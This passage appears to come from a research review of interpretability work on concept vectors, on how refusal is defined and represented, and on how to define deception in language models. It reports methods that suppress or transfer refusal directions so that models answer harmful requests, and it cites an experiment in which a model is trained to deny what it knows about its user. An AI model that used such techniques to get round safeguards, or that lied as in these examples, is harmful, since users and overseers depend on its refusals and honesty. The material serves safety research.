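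Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer, they averaged the activations over each story, skipping its first 50 tokens, and then took the difference between the two sides' means.

#### Stability

With only 8 stories per side, the vectors separated unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors computed from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and the cosine similarity to 0.91–0.93. Vectors computed from separate halves of the full set had a median cosine similarity of 0.994–0.995.

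The small-sample figures show that two vectors can sort cases similarly while pointing in quite different directions, which is a reason to compare categories as well as vectors. The split-half figure shows that the method is reproducible, but not that the vectors capture the described concepts, since any quirk in the writing models' output would appear in both halves.

A harder test leaves out a whole group of stories when computing the vectors. Vectors computed without one of the languages separated the stories in that language with a median AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999. Leaving out a genre gave 0.999 to 1.000, and leaving out a writing model gave 0.993 to 0.998. The vectors' directions changed more than the classifications did. Vectors computed separately from the two writing models' stories had a median cosine similarity of about 0.87, so each vector depends partly on which model wrote the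 stories.

How a story was presented to the model mattered less. Scherbakov and colleagues tried five formats, such as plain text and a chatbot's reply, and the average cosine between formats ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Concepts about how somebody writes or reasons, like verbosity, changed most, while moral and emotional ones, like comforting and tormenting, hardly changed.

#### Real text and steering

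The stories are synthetic, so the researchers also looked for the concepts in 128,000 conversations between people and chatbots and 128,000 passages of web text. They ranked the texts by how strongly a few tokens in each pointed along the vector, and kept the top 128 for each side of each pair. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the description and judged whether the marked words clearly expressed the intended side of the contrast. All 1,036 features had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and 920 to 953 of them, depending on the family, had at least 64 confirmed examples in one of the two collections.

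The study set no threshold, so it reports neither coverage nor excess. Its closest measure is the judge's acceptance rate, which was between 49 and 54 per cent of the candidates. If we treat the top 128 texts as the category, about half of them are excess. Some of this excess is unavoidable because a rare concept may not have 128 examples in the collection. Coverage is unknown because nobody judged the low-ranked texts.

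The researchers tested steering with neutral prompts drafted by gpt-oss-120b, keeping 24 usable ones for each of 1,035 pairs. They added the vector, or its negative, while the instruction-tuned models answered. The judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, staying relevant and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. The vectors can therefore steer answers as well as sort stories, though a typical steered answer scored well below the maximum of 2.

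Neighbouring concepts complicate all of these tests. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth and coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the vector for empathy and indifference. The two vectors differ by more than the noise in the estimates, but a text that scores highly on one will usually score highly on the other. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence for a concept, not as proof that this particular feature is active.

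### Comparing models through relations between concepts

The vectors of two models still have no common coordinates, so the researchers compared relations between vectors. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. In RSA, researchers give two systems the same items, measure how similar each pair of items is within each system, and correlate the two resulting tables of similarities. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes such a table as a record of which distinctions a brain region or a model emphasises. The practical advantage, as *Representational geometry* explains, is that researchers don't have to match each neuron in one system to a unit in the other.

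The method also solves the earlier problem of the rotated network. Rotation changes coordinates but preserves distances and angles within a network. The average harmful prompt therefore lies exactly 2 units from the average harmless one in both the original and the rotated copy, even though their refusal vectors are at a right angle to each other.

In this study the items are the concept vectors. For each of the three instruction-tuned models, Scherbakov and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of the 1,036 vectors, or 536,130 values per model. A concept's similarity profile is the list of its cosines with the other 1,035. For each concept, they computed the rank correlation between its profiles in two models. The median correlation was 0.987, and nine in ten concepts were above 0.967. Procedural concepts had the lowest correlations, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868.

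Another comparison uses the words that each vector promotes. Multiplying a vector by a model's output weights gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the vector would make the highest-scoring tokens more likely. For the same concept in two models, the top 20 words had an average intersection over union of 0.028, or roughly one shared word, against 0.001 for unrelated concepts. Restricting the lists to English content words raised the overlap only to 0.055.

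The overlap between the models' word lists (0.028) is much lower than their agreement in geometry (0.987), partly because of how the models write. For "instant gratification", Qwen's list includes "hurry" and "immediately", Llama's includes "immediate" and the fragment "apid", and Gemma's includes *cepat*, Indonesian for "fast". Lists with close meanings can share no words, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the concepts differ. It mainly shows that agreement in geometry does not carry over to every way of reading a vector.

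Scherbakov and colleagues infer from the high correlation that one of the three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts are neighbours and how they cluster. They add that this removes the need to validate results across models. The restriction to broad questions matters because a few broad contrasts account for much of the geometry. In Qwen3-8B, four directions account for half of the vectors' total squared length. The largest, which roughly separates good concepts, like collaboration, from bad ones, like sabotage, accounts for 23.8 per cent. The six largest directions have close counterparts in the other two models. Models that classify the same concepts as good, orderly or candid will produce similar profiles for most concepts, even if they draw finer distinctions differently.

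*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how representational similarity analysis (RSA) can mislead. In its experiment, small networks computed features of varying difficulty. Under RSA, two networks that both computed a hard feature, whether a sum is odd or even, looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. RSA tracked whatever dominated the activations, which was not always what the network computed.

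*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses linear networks and finds that RSA reliably reflects function only if the constraints on a network allow just one similarity table. Otherwise the correlation varies unpredictably, whether or not the networks compute the same function. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that functionally equivalent networks can have quite different tables when the inputs have symmetries. Neither theoretical result concerns large language models directly, but they make it hard to infer what the models do from a correlation of 0.987.

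### The contribution of the shared stories

All three models process the same stories. Almost any network will produce similar activations for two stories with similar text, so part of the agreement between the models may come from the texts rather than the models.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show how large this effect can be. They made two networks by adding heavy random noise to an image classifier's weights, then compared the first layers of the two with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that runs from 0 to 1. The random networks scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a version of it with further training. To correct for this, they measured the similarity of the raw images, estimated how much of each network's table it predicted, and subtracted that part.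 The score for the random networks fell to 0.43, and the score for the related pair fell to 0.72. The problem was worst in early layers. Scherbakov and colleagues compare middle layers of trained models, where the effect is probably smaller, but they do not apply this kind of correction.

The researchers' own analysis gives reason for concern, because the stories on the two sides of a pair use different words. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier built from word counts alone, with no neural network, separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986, and removing the 107 most common function words barely changed this. An AUROC near 1 for a model's vector on unseen English stories is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents the concept. Tests on a held-out language are more informative because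 English word counts can't be used to classify Mandarin stories, but a vector that encoded the meaning of "sorry" could pass them too.

In at least one respect, agreement between models seems to come partly from the vocabulary. Some vectors need many stories before they stabilize, and these are largely the same vectors in every model, with rank correlations between models of 0.91 to 0.96. The similarity between the words on the two sides of a pair predicts this stability fairly well, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.65.

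Scherbakov and colleagues do not compare the models' geometry with a geometry built from words alone. The comparison would be simple, since the word-count classifier already gives a vector for each pair. Researchers could compute the cosines between these 1,036 vectors, correlate the resulting table with each model's, and measure how much agreement between the models remains after controlling for the word-based table.

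A rough calculation shows what such a test would have to find. Treat 0.987 as an ordinary correlation between two models' tables, and suppose the words-only table correlates at *w* with both. The correlation that remains between the models is

(0.987 − *w*²) ÷ (1 − *w*²)

The remaining correlation would be 0.98 if *w* were 0.5, 0.87 if *w* were 0.95, and 0.35 if *w* were about 0.99. Word counts would therefore have to reproduce the models' geometry almost perfectly to account for the agreement, which seems unlikely. But the stories also share plots, situations and the tendencies of the two models that wrote them, which word counts only partly capture.

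The paper includes a word-masking test that partly answers the objection. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive English words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place", then recomputed the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, while "universalism" fell to 0.91 and "utilitarian push" to 0.78. Masking 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above. So the vectors do not depend on a handful of giveaway words. However, the test covers only ten pairs in one model and leaves all the less distinctive words in place. It also measures the stability of single vectors rather than the agreement between models that the objection is about.

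Other evidence suggests that language models share more than word statistics. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, ran the kind of control that is missing here. They placed about 300 words in short templates, such as one about a typical situation involving the word, and compared 23 base models from six families. CKA at matching depths was above 0.7 for most pairs of models. This was clearly higher than in the comparison with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, and higher than when the researchers scrambled the words of the templates. The control does not transfer directly, because it used single words in fixed sentences rather than contrasts between stories, but it makes a purely lexical explanation less plausible.

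Hu and colleagues also measured how changing the template shifts each word's activations, and compared the pattern in other models with that in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in their sample. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, matched Qwen2.5-32B's pattern more closely (correlation 0.78). Testing three instruction-tuned models of similar size and ability may therefore favour the claim that one can replace the others.

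Statistical calibration would not separate the influence of the stories from that of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for the values that a network's width and number of layers produce by themselves. After the correction, little evidence remains that models converge on one global geometry, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remains. A rank correlation of 0.987 over a thousand concepts cannot arise by chance, so the result would presumably pass a test against shuffled concepts. But shuffling also breaks the link between the models' vectors and the stories that produced them, so either the stories or the models could explain why the result passed.

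A better test would give the models different stories for the same definitions, computing one model's vectors from Qwen's stories and another's from DeepSeek's, and then compare the two tables. If the correlation stayed high, it would be due to the shared definitions rather than the texts. Giving each model a different half of the collection would be a weaker test, because the two halves produce nearly identical vectors within each model.

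Even a high correlation in that test would not mean that one model could stand in for another when studying behaviour. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered towards the antagonists at full strength, 47 per cent of Qwen's answers became highly repetitive, compared with 19 per cent of Llama's and 2 per cent of Gemma's. They also had the three models work as coding agents on tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass. Fear scores rose in all three as failures accumulated, but only Llama moved away from planning, and only Gemma moved from claiming no feelings towards acknowledging them. The researchers chose the layers and tokens that showed the clearest patterns, so these differences are only suggestive.

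RSA also cannot measure coverage or excess, because it compares vectors with one another and does not identify which cases a feature picks out. The collections of real text could provide that information. All three model families ranked the same conversations and web passages, and the researchers have each family's top 128 for every concept, but they do not report how many of those texts the families share.

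## How can refusal be defined, and does it recur across models?

A workable core definition of refusal is that a model declines a request that it understands and could carry out. Researchers can check all three conditions from behaviour alone. The response must make plain that the model will not do what the user asked, and the way it describes the request usually shows that the model understood it.

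Capability is the hardest to check, because a model that refuses a request doesn't show whether it could have fulfilled it. One solution is to also test the model on a harmless request of the same kind. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) builds such pairs from shared templates. One pair asks how to find a phone number, with a real but sensitive target in one version and a harmless target in the other. If a model answers the harmless version but refuses the sensitive one, inability is an unlikely explanation.

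### Hard cases

The definition mentions neither harm nor the reason for declining, and this settles several awkward cases.

| Response | In the core? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to write a phishing email | Yes | Meets all three conditions |
| Declines to say how to "kill the lights" in a room | Yes | The request need not be harmful |
| Says it can't find a fictional person's phone number | No | The task is impossible |
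| Says it is "unable" to list the benefits of yoga | Yes | The model can do this, whatever it says |
| Asks which of two files the user means | No | It has not declined yet |
| Declines to name a dangerous dose and offers a helpline | Yes | The offer does not undo the refusal |
| Quietly answers a safer question | No | Nothing tells the user that it has declined |
| Answers one part and declines another | The declined part only | Each part is a request of its own |

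The core of the definition must include refusals of harmless requests. If it covered only refusals of harmful ones, researchers could no longer ask whether a model's feature tracks harm or declining.

True statements of inability fall outside the core definition of refusal, but wording doesn't reliably identify them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that the chat model Gemma 7B, which normally lists the benefits of yoga when asked, claimed to be unable to do so because yoga can be dangerous after the refusal direction was added. "I can't view images" is a refusal from a model that can view them and a true statement from one that can't, so a comparison should use only requests that every model in it can carry out.

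Partial answers are harder to classify when the request has no separable parts. If a model describes a procedure in deliberately vague terms, judges will disagree about how much has to be missing before the answer counts as declining. The core leaves such answers out, but the test set should include them as near misses, along with the clarifying questions and statements of inability.

A model that acts through software tools carries out a request by making the tool call, whatever the accompanying text says. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examines why refusals that work in conversation fail to carry over to requests involving tools.

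### What datasets and judges count

Most studies define refusal through the tool that scores the responses. The simplest tool is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and any response that contains one counts as a refusal. This method also counts true statements of inability and helpful answers that open with an apology, and it misses refusals in unusual words. The 2024 paper acknowledges that phrase matching doesn't show whether a response is coherent or harmful, so it also uses Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. But safety is different from refusal, because a good answer to a harmless question and a refusal to answer it are both safe.

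Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, use a score based on the first token of the response when they select prompts and directions:

refusal score = log(probability of refusal tokens) − log(probability of all other tokens)

Wang and colleagues collected refusal tokens, which are typical openings such as "Sorry", separately for each language. If these tokens have a combined probability of 0.8 at the start of a response, the score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The score is quick to compute but ignores everything after the first token. For their main results, Wang and colleagues therefore use WildGuard, a model trained to classify whole responses as refusals or compliance.

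Judges can also misclassify responses that neither refuse nor comply. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested a steering method meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The model instead produced repetitive, broken text, and the judge counted every response as a successful attack, although only about one in ten was coherent.

Datasets also differ in scope. Of the eleven kinds of request that Joad and colleagues used, seven would normally lead to refusals in the core sense. Six of these involve safety, content policy or professional advice, and the seventh consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four are requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human being. The core sense therefore covers 64 per cent of the kinds, below the 80 per cent that Haspelmath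 wants from a redefined term. However, all four excluded kinds come from CoCoNot, a dataset about "noncompliance", a broader notion. It seems better to define noncompliance separately than to broaden the definition of refusal to include requests for clarification.

### Recognising harm and declining

The usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests mixes recognised harm with declining, since chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Suppose that activations shift by a vector *u* when a request is harmful and by a vector *v* when the model is about to decline. Suppose also that the model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. With equal numbers of each,

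harmful − harmless = *u* + 0.9*v*

refused − answered = 0.9*u* + *v*

If *u* and *v* are at a right angle and equally long, these two differences have a cosine of 0.994, so sorting the prompts by response instead of by harm changes almost nothing. Researchers can separate *u* from *v* only by using harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Subtracting answered harmful requests from refused harmful ones gives *v* alone, while subtracting refused harmless requests from refused harmful ones gives *u* alone.

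Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these exceptions to study three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows markers that the chat format adds. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They measured which average the exceptions resembled more.

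| | End of the request | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |
| Main basis of the grouping | Harm | Refusal |

The pattern held on average in all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. The two averages came from the same kinds of request at both positions, so the position alone changed what they separated. A contrast between harmful and harmless requests may therefore not always give a harm direction. The 2024 paper used that contrast but read the activations after the end of the request, so its direction is probably closer to refusing than to recognising harm.

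Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

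Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task on which the two would have different effects. They asked the models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. The models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", which suggests that the models now represented the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

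The second result is weak by itself, because a direction that promotes negative answers would also leave the answer as "No". Reversing the refusal direction is more informative, because it tended to produce "Certainly", even for harmless requests. If the direction represented harm, reversing it should have made those requests seem safer. The direction seems instead to control something closer to saying yes or no.

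Harm and refusal separate less cleanly for individual requests than they do on average. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness measure as a classifier, with a threshold of zero in every model, and tested it on the exceptions.

| Model | Harmless but refused, classified correctly | Harmful but answered, classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
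| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

Llama 2 apparently detected the harm in nearly all the harmful requests that it answered. For the other two models, the classifier missed more than 40 per cent of such requests. Those models may often have answered because they had not detected the harm, or zero may have been a poor threshold for them. The averages do not show this difference between the models.

Zhao and colleagues also found that after training on up to 400 examples of compliance, models began to answer harmful requests, while the harmfulness measure hardly changed. This fits the idea that recognising harm is separate from declining. But they report similar results for the refusal representation, which is a problem for the refusal direction, because a measure of declining ought to change when a model stops declining.

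Bosco and Srinivasan found a related separation in Falcon-Mamba, a model that passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. Amplifying the direction that best detected harmful requests did not control refusal, but amplifying the difference in means did.

### Inability inside the model

Although the core excludes statements of inability, a model's own feature may include them. Son and colleagues tested this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has a request that the model can't answer, such as one about a fictional person, and a request that it should decline for safety, privacy or policy reasons, plus an answerable version of each. They studied Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and a version of each model that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

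Son and colleagues computed one direction for inability and one for safety, each by subtracting the answerable versions. At the layer where the two agreed most, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. They also report that each direction, scaled to length one, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the direction halfway between them. This figure follows from the cosine *c* as √((1 + *c*)/2), so it adds no evidence. Two directions at a right angle would still score 0.71.

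A better test is to train a classifier on one kind of refusal and try it on the other. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on inability refusals, about as accurate as on safety refusals. A classifier trained on inability refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues conclude that the models first determine that they will refuse and then specify the grounds in later layers. In the last layer, the direction common to both kinds promotes words like "sorry", and the difference between the two kinds separates words about availability from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

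In these models, a direction computed from safety refusals would probably also pick up many statements of inability. It would therefore cover more than the core definition does, much as the Russian Dative marks more than recipients. This doesn't justify widening the definition, because the models also treat safety refusals and statements of inability differently. Joad and colleagues found that after they suppressed the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, beyond their abilities or based on treating the model as human. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so their result covers clear cases and may not extend to borderline ones.

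The starting contrast can even produce a direction that hardly involves safety. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) derives a direction from vision-language models' responses to questions that the image doesn't contain enough evidence to answer. Adding it increased refusals in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Between 43 and 82 per cent of the new refusals cited missing evidence, while new safety refusals reached at most 1.1 per cent. Researchers could reasonably call this a refusal direction, but most of the responses it produces give a reason that, if true, would put them outside the core.

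### One direction or several

The claim that a single direction controls refusal began with the 2024 paper, which tested 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate vector at every layer and position after the request. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on a separate validation set with little effect on other behaviour. The chosen direction still controlled refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless new requests.

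The test prompts were new, so selection alone does not explain the result. But the size of the effect varied between model families. On another test set, with each model's default instructions in place, suppressing the direction led Qwen models to give harmful answers to 78 to 84 per cent of requests, compared with 4 to 23 per cent for Llama 2 models. Much of this gap depended on the default instructions.

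More than one direction can control refusal in a model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They required that adding a direction cause refusals and that suppressing it prevent them without changing responses to harmless requests. They found cones of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone consists of all combinations λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … in which the *b*'s are directions at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. The cones had up to five dimensions, though in smaller models the higher-dimensional ones contained many directions that worked poorly.

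Two directions at right angles may still belong to one mechanism, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this and introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if suppressing either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. Several directions approximately met this criterion and still affected refusals, although each additional direction tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of several independent directions also added up.

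These results rule out a unique refusal direction, but they are weaker evidence that models have several distinct reasons to refuse. The researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated with the usual difference-in-means direction, so the directions may be several ways of producing one behaviour. Optimisation can also find directions that play little part in normal processing. Wollschläger and colleagues tested for this and found that changing only the input text could weaken one of the independent directions, so ordinary inputs can at least affect that direction.

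Joad and colleagues examined the latents of sparse autoencoders. A small group of latents was active across all eleven kinds of request, and a longer list was specific to one or a few kinds. Some of the shared latents received harm-related labels on one dataset and labels about missing capabilities on another. A direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds changed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals in the three models. The effects of directions from single kinds varied much more. Suppressing the one from harmless requests that sound dangerous changed 73.5 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 32.9 per cent in Llama 3 and 4.0 per cent in Gemma 2. The same method and kind of prompt can evidently produce directions with quite different roles in different models.

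### Transfer across languages and across models

Wang and colleagues use "universal" to mean that the refusal direction works across human languages within one model, not across models. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Suppressing a direction computed from English prompts made every model they tested answer more harmful requests in every language. In three models, directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect on other languages, with compliance near or above 90 per cent.

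Comparing directions across languages requires no map between coordinate systems, because the same network processes all the languages. The result shows that Llama and Gemma each use much the same direction in different languages, but not that Llama's direction corresponds to Gemma's.

The models also refuse more often in some languages than in others. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of harmful requests in English and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues report that models often separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English, even though the refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages. Much of the difference may therefore come from failures to recognise harm, or to understand the request at all, and less from failures to decline requests the models recognise as harmful.

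Bosco and Srinivasan tested transfer between models. They fitted a rotation between two models' activations on the same prompts, used it to map a refusal direction from the first model to the second, and suppressed that direction in the second. The target models included Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model RWKV-6, and Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space blocks. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers.

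| Target | Source | No intervention | Carried-over direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama 3.1 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama 3.1 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space blocks | Llama 3.1 | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention blocks | Llama 3.1 | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the carried-over direction had about as much effect as the model's own, which gave 41.5 per cent unsafe answers. This is good evidence that the two directions play the same causal role despite the difference in architecture. The evidence is weaker for the attention blocks of Zamba2 and for RWKV-6, where a random direction alone raised the share of unsafe answers to a third.

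Bosco and Srinivasan go further and say that the rotation shows a shared representation, since a rotation can't create the target's refusal direction. But a rotation can map any direction to any other, and they fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts, so it may have learned to match that contrast. They partly address this problem by holding out the hardest category of prompts. The carried-over harm classifier then scored an AUROC of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the target's own classifier. Fitting the rotation on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would be a stronger test.

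Results from other settings show the limits of defining refusal as a direction in the activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that, in one reasoning model, steering reversed only 39 per cent of refusals when the model's written reasoning stayed fixed, but 94 per cent when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering. The text the model has already written therefore helps sustain the refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports that, in tool-using agents, low activation along the refusal direction predicted unsafe tool calls in every model, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. However, the effect of suppressing the direction was inconsistent across model families, with the rate of tool calls rising in some and falling in others, by about 5 to 22 percentage points.

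### Which models meet the definition

The behaviour of many chat models shows that they refuse in the core sense. This doesn't establish that they have a feature matching the definition, and none of these studies measured coverage or excess against a definition of this kind. The most direct evidence comes from the three models that Zhao and colleagues studied. At least on average, the models' activations at the end of the prompt cluster as the definition requires, with refused harmless requests near other refusals and answered harmful requests near other answers.

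The 2024 paper gives causal evidence that each of its 13 models has a direction that affects whether it declines a request, but ordinary harmful and harmless prompts can't show where exceptions fall along that direction. The same is true of Falcon-Mamba, in which a direction from another model also has a similar effect. The reasoning model and the agents meet the definition less clearly, since a direction explains only part of their behaviour.

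Refusal is defined by what a model does, and a single direction is one way a network might do it. A model that declined requests without such a direction would still be refusing. The causal evidence also does not show that there is only one such direction, since several directions can each be necessary for refusal, and several can each be enough to cause it.

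## How can deception be defined, and does it recur across models?

A response usually shows whether a model has refused, but not whether it has deceived anyone. The same false sentence can be a mistake, a line in a story or a lie, depending on what the speaker believes and wants. A definition of deception therefore needs conditions that cannot be checked from a transcript alone.

Philosophers usually start with lying. James Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), explains that no definition is universally accepted. Under the traditional definition, people lie when they tell someone something they believe is false and intend that person to believe it. For language models, we can split this into an assertion, the speaker's belief that it is false, and an aim to cause a false belief.

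The traditional definition requires only a statement, which can be a joke or an actor's line. Some philosophers instead require an assertion, which on several accounts invites the listener to trust the speaker. The stricter requirement suits language models better because so much of what they write is fiction.

By the traditional definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. By this definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Someone who repeats a false report in good faith has not lied.

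The aim is the most disputed part. A witness who fears the defendant may give false testimony without intending anybody to believe it, and many philosophers still call this a lie. People can also deceive without lying. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before.

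### What can researchers check from outside?

Researchers can read the assertion in the transcript and often check whether it is true, but they need indirect evidence of the model's belief. They usually ask the same question under a neutral prompt and treat a correct answer as a sign that the model holds the correct belief. This assumes that the belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

Behaviour in the same setting is better evidence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model chose feminine forms such as *je suis allée* when it translated a sentence about the user into French, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

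*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defends a behavioural view of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so if we know two of the three, we can often estimate the third. We can usually take an animal's desires, such as hunger, for granted, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. A chat model also does little except write text, so if it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement expresses its belief.

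Smith and colleagues define strategic deception, in line with Ward and colleagues (2023) and others, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The aim seems even harder to observe than the belief, but some formal definitions of it refer only to behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each agent knows and what its choices affect. In one example, a defender is either strong or weak, and an opponent attacks only if the defender retreats. Because weakness is rare, the defender does best by always defending, which makes it look strong.

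An agent intends an outcome if it would accept a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed. For example, suppose the opponent is guaranteed never to attack. The defender would then choose the honest policy of retreating when weak, so its reason for defending was to prevent an attack.

Researchers could run a similar test on a model that plays an estate agent and denies that a house has termites. They could tell the model that the buyer has already read the inspection report. If it still denied the termites, the denial would look more like a habit than an attempt to change the buyer's mind. Such tests need no access to the model's internals, but they rely on the assumption that the model has aims that stay the same when the situation changes.

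### Two candidate cores

Under a narrow definition, a model deceives when it asserts something it takes to be false at the time. A wider definition covers anything a model says, does or withholds in order to make someone believe a falsehood. The philosopher Joseph Ellin makes nearly the same distinction. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes him as calling a lie a statement the speaker believes to be false, while deception covers misleading truths, misleading actions and withheld information.

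"Takes to be false" needs a behavioural criterion, such as that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and also acts on the correct answer. If researchers used a truth probe to judge what the model takes to be false, they would be testing the probe against a definition that depends on it.

| Case | Narrow core | Wider core |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misconception that it shares | No | No |
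| Writes a liar's lines in a story | No, since it asserts nothing | No |
| Gives users wrong answers because the operator told it to | Yes | Only if it aims to mislead and not merely to comply |
| Gives a wrong answer, then announces that it did so on purpose | Yes | No |
| Praises an essay that it otherwise rates as poor | Yes | Only if it wants the writer to believe the praise |
| Leaves out a known defect so that a buyer will think there is none | No | Yes |
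| Selects true facts that suggest a false conclusion | No | Yes |
| Denies a defect that it knows about, to make a sale | Yes | Yes |

The wider core includes more ways of misleading, but it leaves out known falsehoods that mislead nobody, which the narrow core includes. Suppose a test set has 20 lies meant to mislead, 20 known falsehoods that mislead nobody, 20 misleading truths or omissions, and 40 honest answers. Each core then has 40 cases, and the two share 20. A feature that matched the narrow core perfectly would have only 50 per cent coverage of the wider core, and 50 per cent of the feature's category would be excess. Researchers who had not said which core they meant might conclude that the model had a poor deception feature.

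Flattery is hard to classify because a model may praise everything out of habit rather than to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts white lies as intentionally deceptive, so a kind motive does not rule out deception. Smith and colleagues exclude flattery because developers can measure and reduce it without knowing what the model intends. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it does not settle whether a particular compliment meets either definition.

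Philosophers disagree about whether deception must aim at false beliefs or can also prevent true ones, according to the abstract of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The wider core, as worded here, does not cover a model that merely keeps a user ignorant by omission.

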